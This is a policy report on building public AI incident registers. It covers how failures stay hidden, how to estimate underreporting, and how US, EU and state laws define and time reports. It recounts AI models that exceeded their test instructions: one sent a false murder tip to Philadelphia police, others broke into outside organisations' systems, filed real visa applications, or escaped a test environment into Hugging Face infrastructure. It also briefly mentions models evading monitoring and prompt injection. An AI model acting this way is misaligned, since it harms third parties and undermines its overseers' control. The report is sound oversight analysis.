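# Public incident reporting for deployed AI that firms cannot suppress

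## How AI failures are reported and how they stay hidden

AI incident reporting means collecting accounts of the harm that deployed AI systems cause or nearly cause. Aviation, medicine, road transport and consumer finance have had similar reporting systems for decades, and most proposals for AI borrow from them. Engineers and regulators use the reports to find recurring faults, and customers and courts can use them to judge a product on its record. However, the firm behind a system usually holds the logs, often learns of a failure first, and may lose customers or lawsuits if it reports the failure.

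A 2026 case had small effects but shows many of the difficulties in reporting AI failures. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the US company Anthropic, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, and it described an invented sighting of someone who matched the description near a street mentioned on the page. ABC News printed the text in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The tip ends by asking the police to get in touch, but the model left no name or contact details, as Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*.

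Anthropic had told Claude to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, but had not asked it to submit a tip. The instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out sending forms. Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police had not known about it until then, according to the Associated Press, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They searched the website's records and found the message in the spam. It had never reached a homicide investigator, and officials did not explain why it had gone to spam.

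On October 9 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described this case and several others without naming the organisations involved, and described their real-world impact as "minimal". The Philadelphia police identified themselves in a statement, which CBS News covered in *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), and gave the date Anthropic had notified them. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic said it was changing its training, and it turned off live internet access for its internal tests.

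*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) identifies at least three separate delays in the episode. The tip went out on July 18, the firm learned of it 72 days later, on September 28, and the police heard nine days after that. The public report followed two days later. Nearly all of the "delay in detecting and reporting" was therefore in detecting. A law requiring firms to report within a fixed number of days of discovery would have affected only the nine days, and the deadline would never start for a firm that never reads its logs. Only a duty to look for incidents could have shortened the first 72 days.

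### The terms, and the channels that exist

An incident is an event in which an AI system in use caused harm or contributed to it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. By these definitions, the Philadelphia tip was a near miss, because a detective with little other evidence might have spent days on it. Anthropic was running a test, but the model still counts as in use because it was operating on a live public website.

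*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident and finds that they differ on whether harm must have occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes "near harm" as well as harm, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the European Union's AI Act define incidents by harm that has occurred.

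Three US agencies instead start from what the system does. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as a significant action that an AI agent takes without instruction and that compromises its operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI.) The action need not harm anyone outside the firm. Hoefer thinks another of Anthropic's cases fits this definition well. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form could not load it, found the real one on a State Department website, and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. None went through. The Philadelphia tip fits less easily. Because the instructions did not rule out using forms, calling it a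 control incident means arguing that the model broke an implicit limit, and a firm that preferred not to report it could argue that the model broke none.

The developer is the firm that builds the AI model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system with customers, patients or the public. Anthropic was both in Philadelphia. More often, a hospital or a bank buys a product that runs on another firm's model. The deployer then sees the patient or customer, while the developer may see the technical fault, so neither has all the information about a failure. More than 400 people attended a federal workshop on managing incidents in May 2026. NIST, the US standards institute, announced the findings in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which still listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

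A register is the collection of incident reports, together with the rules on who may add, see and remove them. Reporting is mandatory when the law requires it and penalises failure to report, and voluntary when nobody is obliged to do it. Anthropic's October publication was voluntary, as were the six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour that OpenAI disclosed in September. An outside report comes from someone other than the firm, such as a user, relative, doctor, worker or researcher.

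CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, argued in 2024 that a country needs all of these together because each has gaps on its own. It found that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Firms' own monitoring has gaps too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of production incidents. They add that some harms, especially those spread thinly over many people, may come to light only if the people affected speak up.

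Three kinds of channel already exist for AI:

- Volunteers and international bodies compile databases from news stories, which FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, thinks probably hold a small fraction of all incidents.
- Some governments, including the EU and California, require certain firms to report certain serious incidents to an official body.
- Consumers and patients can complain to financial, product-safety and medical regulators, whose forms mostly predate modern AI and cover it only where it turns up in their field.

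The news databases depend on what has already become public. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, counts three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models broke into. Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth.

In the United States, whether incident reporting is mandatory or voluntary is currently unclear. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and then put an official in charge of designing the process. Days later, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices that include telling affected parties, the government and the public.

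### Eight ways a failure stays out of public view

1. Nobody looks. In July 2026 Anthropic went back over more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, as Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The targets had not noticed either, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026). Even that search missed a batch of records. Anthropic came across the batch in August, while it was assembling material for an outside investigator, and found in it a fourth break-in that dated from January, SecurityWeek reported.

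2. The event does not count as an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI told both the public and the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* sets this against assessments that US state laws may be a poor fit for such events, and the wording of California's statute suggests why. It covers loss of control of a model where that causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer, with an exception for tests designed to draw out that behaviour. A break-in that injures nobody can fall between the two.

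3. The firm does not send it. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic in August 2026 for logs and for answers about the break-ins. In his follow-up letter Casar (2026) complained that the company had released no logs and had not fully answered most of his questions, among them how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container. A congressman's letter does not compel an answer. Nor did much else at the time: Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that a US company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless there is a data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or some trigger specific to its industry.

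4. The firm sends it late. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip 81 days after it arrived on their own website. Had the message gone to a detective instead of to spam, the warning would have come long after anyone had acted on it.

5. The firm sends it with the content blacked out. A report's narrative is the part that tells in words what happened, and confidential business information is the legal label under which a firm asks an agency to withhold part of a report from the public. Tesla has used that label to keep the narratives of crash reports out of the US road-safety regulator's public data.

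6. The agency keeps it secret. For about two decades, until 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration let some makers of medical devices file malfunctions in summary reports that stayed outside its public database. The firms had reported, and the regulator knew, but a surgeon who searched the database would not have found the reports.

7. A contract binds the injured person to silence. Suppose a family sues over advice that a chatbot gave a teenager. The company offers to settle on condition that nobody discusses the facts, and the family, which needs the money, signs. The best witness to the incident can then no longer make an outside report without risking the settlement.

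8. Somebody closes the register. In 2018 Mick Mulvaney, then acting head of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, told a meeting of bankers that he saw nothing in the law that required him to keep its complaint database public. The database stayed up that time, but the remark showed how far a public record can depend on the official in charge.

Failures can stay hidden in several of these ways without anyone acting in bad faith. A team can overlook a batch of logs, or interpret a vague definition in the way that creates less work, and the public is no better informed than if the firm had lied. This is one reason penalties for concealment cannot ensure on their own that failures are reported.

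Each step in designing a register addresses one or more of the eight ways failures stay hidden. Estimates of missing reports show how many failures nobody has looked for or reported. Legal triggers address classification, deadlines address lateness, and penalties discourage firms from staying quiet. Outside reports bypass the firm, provided that contracts cannot gag the people who would make them. Publication rules limit what a firm may redact and what an agency may withhold, and a statute can protect the register from later officials who dislike it. Analysis and audits come last because they depend on reports, though an audit can also make the firm recheck its logs.

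### When a firm has good reason to withhold

Withholding information sometimes protects people other than the firm. A report on a chatbot may contain the conversation that went wrong, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. Even with the name deleted, the remaining details may identify the person. Sidhu and colleagues note that privacy concerns arise even earlier, with the logging that lets a firm detect an incident.

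Security is another sound reason to withhold details, at least for a while. In some of the cases that Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Naming the server's owner before the flaw was fixed would have invited attacks, and Anthropic cited the risk of exposing vulnerabilities as one reason for leaving out names and details. That reason weakens once the owner fixes the flaw. Anthropic's other reason, that the organisations had asked not to be named, is harder to assess from outside because an organisation may fear a second attack or may simply be embarrassed.

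A full account of a failure may also reveal trade secrets, such as how a firm's safeguards work or what instructions it gives its models. A user may wrongly blame a chatbot for a harm, and a public register that publishes the claim before anyone has checked it links the firm to something it may not have done. These concerns justify removing a conversation, a server address or a line of instructions, or marking a claim as unverified, but they are much weaker reasons to hide that an event happened, its date or the model involved.

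Another argument for confidentiality is that firms will write less candid reports if they expect them to be used in court. Hoefer points out that a frank account of what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew could be as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, therefore presents voluntary, confidential systems as a model and cites the success of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and others report safety problems in confidence. The comparison supports a confidential channel for near misses. It is weaker support for confidentiality about serious harm, because aviation also has a separate duty to report accidents, and US investigators publish their findings on crashes.

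## Estimating how many failures go unreported

A register may hold few reports about a product because the product is safe or because people aren't reporting incidents. To tell which, the register's designer needs an estimate of how many incidents go unreported. Nobody has a good overall figure for AI, but medicine has had the same problem for decades, and researchers there have searched for unreported cases.

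### The four filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route from a harm to a public database as a funnel with filters. Suppose a hospital's AI tool leaves an allergy out of a patient's summary, and the patient reacts badly to a drug. Somebody has to notice the reaction (detection) and trace it to the missing line in the summary, though the illness or a doctor's mistake could equally explain it (attribution). The hospital has to make and keep a record (recording), and that record has to reach someone who reports it (disclosure). News-based databases add two more filters, because their editors or software must pick up the report and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

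The losses multiply. With invented pass rates, 1,000 harms shrink to 30 public incidents:

| Filter | Share that passes | Incidents left | Final count if this filter alone let everything through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 600 | 50 |
| Attribution | 0.5 | 300 | 60 |
| Recording | 0.5 | 150 | 60 |
| Disclosure | 0.2 | 30 | 150 |

Each rate applies only to the incidents that got through the filters above it. Together the filters keep 97% of the harms out of the public count, even though no single rate looks disastrous. The last column is the useful one for designing a reporting system. A law that forced firms to disclose every incident they have recorded would multiply the public count by five, more than removing any other single filter would, but 850 of the 1,000 harms would still be missing.

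The share of failures that get reported varies with the kind of harm. It may also vary between products, so the product with more reports is sometimes the safer one. Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic harm to be reported most often, especially when it affects an English-speaking person with the means to complain. Their examples are a US chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral and a self-driving car in a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. They give cases of algorithmic bias that people pursue through the courts a middling chance. They expect slow harm spread over many people to be reported least often, such as when a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country marks down residents of certain postcodes. No resident can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. This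 ranking is a judgement, and nobody has measured the actual rates.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often one rarely reported harm occurs, in which a US user seeks support about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encourages it or fails to discourage it. OpenAI had disclosed in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to US users of all chatbots and multiplied by the share of undesired responses in OpenAI's own tests, which fell from about 60% at the start of 2024 to about 8% at the end of 2025. This gave roughly 4 million such conversations in 2025. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for that year, only six of which described individual people.

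The 4 million figure is uncertain. OpenAI ran its tests on difficult conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary ones may be lower, and other firms' chatbots may behave differently from ChatGPT. A bad reply also doesn't necessarily injure anyone. But even if the true figure were a hundredth of the estimate, the database would have only one entry for every 3,000 or so conversations with a bad reply. The estimate was possible only because OpenAI chose to publish its figures. As of May 2026, Google had released nothing comparable for Gemini.

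### What automated monitors miss

Software does not yet seem to solve the detection problem, though in principle it could, since an AI service can log everything it does. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of incidents in generative-AI cloud services. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7% and monitors caught the rest. The monitors for generative AI also raised more false alarms, at 11.0% of incidents against 3.8%.

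Part of the explanation is that the services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. One monitor reproduced by Chen and colleagues raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose but replies on time and returns no error code, this kind of monitor counts the call as a success. Chen and colleagues found that users often spotted "invalid inference", their term for when the service runs but the output is wrong or poor.

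Most of these incidents were slow or broken services, and few would count as harm to people. The people who noticed them included Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers. The 38.3% is a share of detected incidents, so it doesn't show how many both people and monitors missed. Still, if monitors often miss failures that cost Microsoft money, they are unlikely to do better with a user who quietly follows bad advice.

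### What the news databases collect

Three public collections try to cover AI incidents of every kind.

The AI Incident Database takes submissions, mostly news articles, and human editors decide what to include. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read rather than searching for cases. The database held 1,460 incidents at that time. By mid-November, the newest entries on its home page had numbers as high as 1828.

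New entries rose from 108 in the three months to January 2026, by Atherton's count, to 148 between May and July. The rise came partly from a wider search, so it doesn't show that AI did a third more harm. In a later roundup, the database's editor explains that reports of faked election videos in Kosovo prompted a search back through the local press for cases that foreign media had ignored (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Many other small countries presumably have similar cases that no editor has looked for.

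The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to gather clusters of news articles and language models to sort them into incidents, "hazards" that could plausibly lead to harm, and unrelated news. It held 14,530 incidents and hazards in spring 2026 and about 19,533 by early December. That is more than ten times the size of the AI Incident Database, but much of the difference comes from what the monitor counts. Its entries for December 1 include a former OpenAI researcher's forecast of a collapse in asset prices and an announcement by Nvidia and SpaceX of a data centre in orbit. One entry combines real attacks on the Canadian government with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network, and what appears to be the same Canadian attack also has a separate entry.

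Duplicates also arise because the monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that resurfaces a month later can become a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for their self-harm cases and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. The monitor can therefore count one event several times and still miss most events.

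AIAAIC, an independent public-interest project, keeps a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, and it too accepts submissions from the public. beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* quotes an older description of the repository as having more than 1,000 entries, and it has probably grown since. Sidhu and colleagues record that AIAAIC's definition of an incident covers an event that "becomes public", which excludes any failure that a firm manages to hide.

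California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, which gives researchers a rare chance to see how dependence on news affects an incident database. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared those mandatory reports with the AI Incident Database. The database had 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in 57% of the months. The average delay before a report was 170 days. Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistical models could not estimate the risk from such data without help from people who knew the industry. They treat the database, which omits minor events and overrepresents famous ones, as evidence about patterns of reporting.

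News coverage of the database's claims may well lead readers to notice and submit more deepfake cases to it, whether or not there is more fraud. Abraham and colleagues recount that the database's blog declared deepfake fraud "a default business model", and that the *Guardian* ran a story four days later under a headline that attributed the claim to a "study".

For most kinds of harm, these databases give a usable minimum once someone removes the duplicates and forecasts. Finding out how far the true number exceeds that minimum requires looking for harm without waiting for reports, as health researchers have done many times.

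### Drug reactions and hospital harm

Drug regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors, nurses and pharmacists choose to send in when they suspect that a drug has harmed a patient. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review gathered studies that compared the number of these reports with the number of reactions found by monitoring in hospitals or general practices. The median underreporting rate was 94%, so in the median study about one reaction in 17 reached the authorities.

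Even life-threatening drug reactions can go unreported. A later review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Of 674 cases over six years, the national programme had received reports of 4%. The review also cites an Australian hospital that reported 71.6% of its severe skin reactions, so higher rates are possible. Reporting rates vary too widely to use the 94% as a correction factor for AI.

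The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice tested hospitals' internal systems for recording harm, using a method that would suit AI well. Reviewers first identified harm in a national sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, and then asked the hospitals whether their systems contained each case. This let them calculate what share of the harm the systems had missed, at least for harm that leaves traces in a patient's record.

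The first study traced patients who left hospital in October 2008. All 189 hospitals had incident reporting systems, according to Fierce Healthcare, and administrators relied heavily on them. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that those systems captured 14% of the harm. Staff did not consider 61% of the events reportable. The other 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but did not report this time.

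The second study began with 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. Reviewers found that a quarter of them had suffered harm. Hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events, and 49% of these were missing from their systems, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, both from 2025. The inspector general could not tell whether another 16% were in the systems. Severe events were no more likely to be recorded than temporary ones.

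The 2012 figure of 86% missed covers incident reporting systems, while the 2025 figure of 49% covers those and every other kind of surveillance. Hospitals most often caught the later events by reviewing medical records (54%) or through real-time patient monitoring (40%). TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* presents the fall as progress, but some of it may come from counting methods that do not depend on anyone filing a report. This is encouraging for a designer, since it suggests that searching records finds harm that staff do not report.

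The 2025 study also tracked how many of the 266 events hospitals reported to outside bodies. Hospitals had recorded 94 of the events. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of those 94, but they reported only five, or a third, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. They voluntarily reported another seven. In total, hospitals reported 12 of the 266 events externally, or fewer than one in 20.

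### Why clinicians do not report

Failures most often go unreported because staff do not think there is anything to report. In the 2025 hospital study, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because they regarded them as known side effects or complications. They could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's illness, TechTarget reports. Some hospitals asked staff to report only serious injury or death, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. After the 2012 study, Relias Media's *The OIG on incident reporting* listed similar explanations, including that nobody could see an error or that the harm was minor.

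Surveys about drug reactions support this. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 62% of 132 health professionals said they had always reported the reactions they suspected. That is hard to reconcile with a 94% underreporting rate unless they failed to suspect most reactions or overestimated how often they had reported them. Of the 55 who had never filed a report, 78% said they would have done so if they had come across a suspected reaction. Not knowing how to report is another obstacle. In *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia*, Hailu and Mohammed (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to report a reaction.

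Failure to recognise harm cannot explain every unreported incident. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* includes a 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that led to major injury and a hospital stay among their Medicare residents. Injuries this serious, such as a broken hip, are hard to overlook, so a penalty may help close this part of the gap.

AI users are probably worse than doctors at recognising harm. A doctor is trained in side effects and has a leaflet that lists them, whereas someone whose loan application fails may not know that the lender used a model in its decision. A concrete list of reportable events, with examples, would probably bring in more reports than a strict general duty to report. The inspector general asked for such a list for hospitals in 2012, and two federal health agencies agreed to it. In 2025 the inspector general was still asking the agencies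 to align their definitions of harm.

### Estimating the total from two lists

When nobody can review a sample of cases, comparing two incomplete lists can give a rough total. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, then fish again and see what share of the second catch is marked.

Suppose that a regulator has 200 incidents on file for a year, a consumer group has 150, and 30 appear on both lists. Together they know of 200 + 150 − 30 = 320. The consumer group found 30 of the regulator's 200, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all incidents, then its 150 cases are 15% of the total, and the total is 1,000. In general:

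estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both

About 680 incidents would then be on neither list. The estimate depends heavily on the fraction's small denominator. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone could put the total between roughly 700 and 1,250.

The assumptions are demanding. Both lists must cover the same kind of event in the same place and period. Device makers have often filed reports late, and a late report looks like a missing one. Every entry must be a real incident. The analyst must recognise when two entries describe the same event. An analyst who misses ten of the 30 matches will estimate a total of 1,500. An incident's presence on one list must not change its chance of being on the other. On at least one list, every incident must have had the same chance of appearing.

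AI incidents badly violate that last assumption, because some make good news stories and most do not. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 incidents occur, of which 200 are newsworthy. List A includes 60% of the newsworthy incidents and 10% of the others, while list B includes 50% and 6.25%.

| Incidents | True number | On list A | On list B | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsworthy | 200 | 120 | 100 | 60 | 200 |
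| Quiet | 800 | 80 | 50 | 5 | 800 |
| All together | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 65 | about 460 |

The lists are the same length as before, but they overlap more because newsworthy cases are more likely to appear on both, and the estimate drops to less than half the true number. Capture-recapture underestimates the total when two sources tend to catch the same cases. It overestimates the total if cases on one list tend to be missing from the other, for example because people rarely complain to both bodies.

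Splitting the incidents into groups and estimating each group separately corrects the error in this example. In practice, the quiet group's estimate would depend on only five matches, and with three it would be 1,333 instead of 800. However the analyst divides the incidents, the estimate leaves out those that have no chance of reaching either list.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor are therefore a poor pair for this purpose. Mengesha and colleagues think it likely that the two draw on substantially overlapping sources, and neither would normally contain a harm that never became public. A total from those two lists is best read as a minimum for the kind of incident that reaches the news. A better pair would receive reports by separate routes, such as a chatbot firm's support tickets and the records of poison-control centres. Matching their records requires the date, place and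 product of each incident, so anyone running a register who wants to estimate what it misses should ask for those three details on every form.

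## Deciding what must be reported, by whom and how soon

A law that makes firms report AI incidents has to settle which events count, which firm must report them, when that firm is considered to know about them, and how long it then has to report. US firms still decide most of this themselves. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes companies choosing what to disclose about AI breakouts, and when and how, while governments demand change. Complete rules are rare elsewhere too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, found only three provisions on serious incidents that state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it, two of them from the EU.

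### Which events count

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires reports of a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four events:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
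- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to draw that out, and so materially raises catastrophic risk.

An analysis by the California Assembly puts the threshold for "catastrophic" at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

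New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier version set its own threshold of 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues record. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a similar framework inspired by SB 53.

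Article 73 of the EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold. A "serious incident" is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a single death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights (such as a ban on discrimination), or serious harm to property or the environment. However, the article covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices.

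Under the Standing General Order issued by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a company must report a serious crash if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whatever the cause. The company must therefore report the crash even if the driver grabbed the wheel one second before impact, and it cannot keep the crash out of the data by blaming the driver. The drawback is that companies must also report crashes in which another driver was entirely at fault.

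A similar rule for chatbots might cover any suicide by a person who had discussed it with the chatbot in the previous 30 days. The rule would include deaths that the chatbot did nothing to cause, so the register would have to label all reported deaths as deaths after use. But a developer could no longer spend months arguing about causation before filing a report.

The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 starts from the system's behaviour, but its definition of a control incident leaves out an important group of failures. NIST, NSA and CISA treat an action as "instructed" if an attacker prompted it, for example by hiding commands in a document that the agent reads. If hidden text in an email causes an agent to send a customer's money to a thief, the guidance does not treat that as primarily a control incident. The distinction helps engineers, who need different defences against attackers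 and against models that misbehave, but it would be a poor limit on a public register because the customer loses the money either way.

The agencies' descriptions also differ. The guidance covers actions that affect nobody outside the firm, while a press release from the NSA (2026) defines control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that switches off its own monitoring and does nothing else fits the guidance but perhaps not the press release. This does little damage in a voluntary document, but if a statute contained the same inconsistency, a firm's lawyers would choose the narrower reading.

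### Which firm must report

SB 53 requires all developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report incidents. It classes those with more than $500 million in revenue as large developers, but this distinction mainly affects other duties. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, large frontier developers must publish safety protocols, while smaller ones have lighter publication duties. New York's reporting duty appears to be narrower. *New York RAISE Act* (the Paypers, November 2026) describes it as applying to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money could therefore have to report in California but not in New York.

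Few firms exceed these thresholds, so a regulator can easily keep track of them, and a small shop that uses a chatbot can ignore the statute. The thresholds also suit a law about catastrophes, since the most capable models are a reasonable place to look for catastrophic risks. But they are much less suitable for a register of everyday harm, because the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to whether someone is using it to sort job applications or mental-health patients.

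The largest omission from the state laws on frontier models is deployers. A hospital, bank or employer that buys an AI product does not have to report incidents under these laws because it did not train the model, even though it is often the only organisation that knows what happened to the patient or applicant. The thresholds also leave out specialist developers whose models are small and cheap, although a hiring tool trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations can still reject thousands of people.

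The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may be above the threshold and still not see incidents, because the model runs on someone else's computers. The company that runs it has the logs but no duty to report. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's law therefore needs reporting along the whole chain from developer to deployer. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Such a worm might have no frontier developer behind it. Matias and Zhang would replace compute thresholds with criteria based on a system's autonomy, the tools it can use and the setting in which it works.

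The EU's approach is closer to this. Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents, whatever its revenue, and a separate article requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider and the authorities. Both firms therefore have reporting duties, even when the provider is the small hiring vendor.

A public register needs reports from both the developer and the customer that deployed the system, because each sees only part of a failure and only the developer can look for similar cases among its other customers. Requiring both will produce duplicates, but an editor can merge reports that share a date, place and product. If only one report were required, each firm might leave it to the other and neither would file.

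### What counts as knowing

If a firm must report only the incidents it knows about, it has a reason not to look for them. Two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, show how this can work. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when federal investigators contacted the company.

Consumer Reports (2026) described both cases in comments to NHTSA, drawing on the investigators' report. Ford had programmes that collected data from its cars to evaluate how the system performed. But the investigators found that Ford had never intended them for reporting under the Standing General Order and had not designed them to transmit crash data.

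Under the order, a company's duty to report begins when it receives "notice" of a crash. Ford's reporting period for the San Antonio crash therefore began no earlier than the social media post, and the order gave Ford no reason to build a system for learning of crashes sooner. A rival whose cars automatically send crash data to headquarters would have to report more crashes, and report them earlier, so it might well look more dangerous in the public figures. This is true even if Ford didn't avoid the data on purpose, because a firm that simply never gets round to collecting it gains the same advantage.

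Consumer Reports proposes that a manufacturer with the technical capability to receive data from its vehicles or monitor them should have a duty to identify and report incidents. That duty would have applied to Ford, whose cars were already sending data. On its own, though, the proposal would give firms an incentive to avoid the duty by leaving out the capability. An AI company could delete its logs after a day, or sell a version that keeps none. The rule therefore also needs to specify a minimum set of data sources that every firm must keep and check.

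US medical device rules have useful wording on when a firm must report. A manufacturer must report when it becomes aware of information, from any source, that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. In general, it counts as aware once any employee is, so a complaint to the support desk is enough, even if nobody forwards it to the legal department. Similarly, under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, the reporting period could also start when the developer learned of facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred.

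A duty to look for incidents burdens firms and could also harm users, since a chatbot company could take it as a reason to read more of their private conversations. The law can limit this by listing the sources that a firm must check. Complaints, support messages, legal claims, alerts from existing safety filters and news stories that name the product would reveal many incidents without anyone reading through ordinary chats. Harm that appears in none of these sources would go unnoticed without outside reports or audits.

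### When the deadline begins

The current rules differ as much over the start of the deadline as over its length:

| Rule | Time allowed | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, in the governor's description |
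| EU, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident |
| NHTSA's Standing General Order | 5 days for serious crashes | The company receives notice |
| Federal cyber rule, not yet final | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | The firm reasonably believes an incident occurred, or pays |

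The federal cyber incident reporting rule is the closest thing to a national reporting duty that might soon cover some AI failures. It is based on a 2022 statute and would apply to firms in critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. The rule missed its statutory deadline, as SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes, and then missed the September target too. On November 10 it was still waiting for White House review, according to Mascellino (2026), *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

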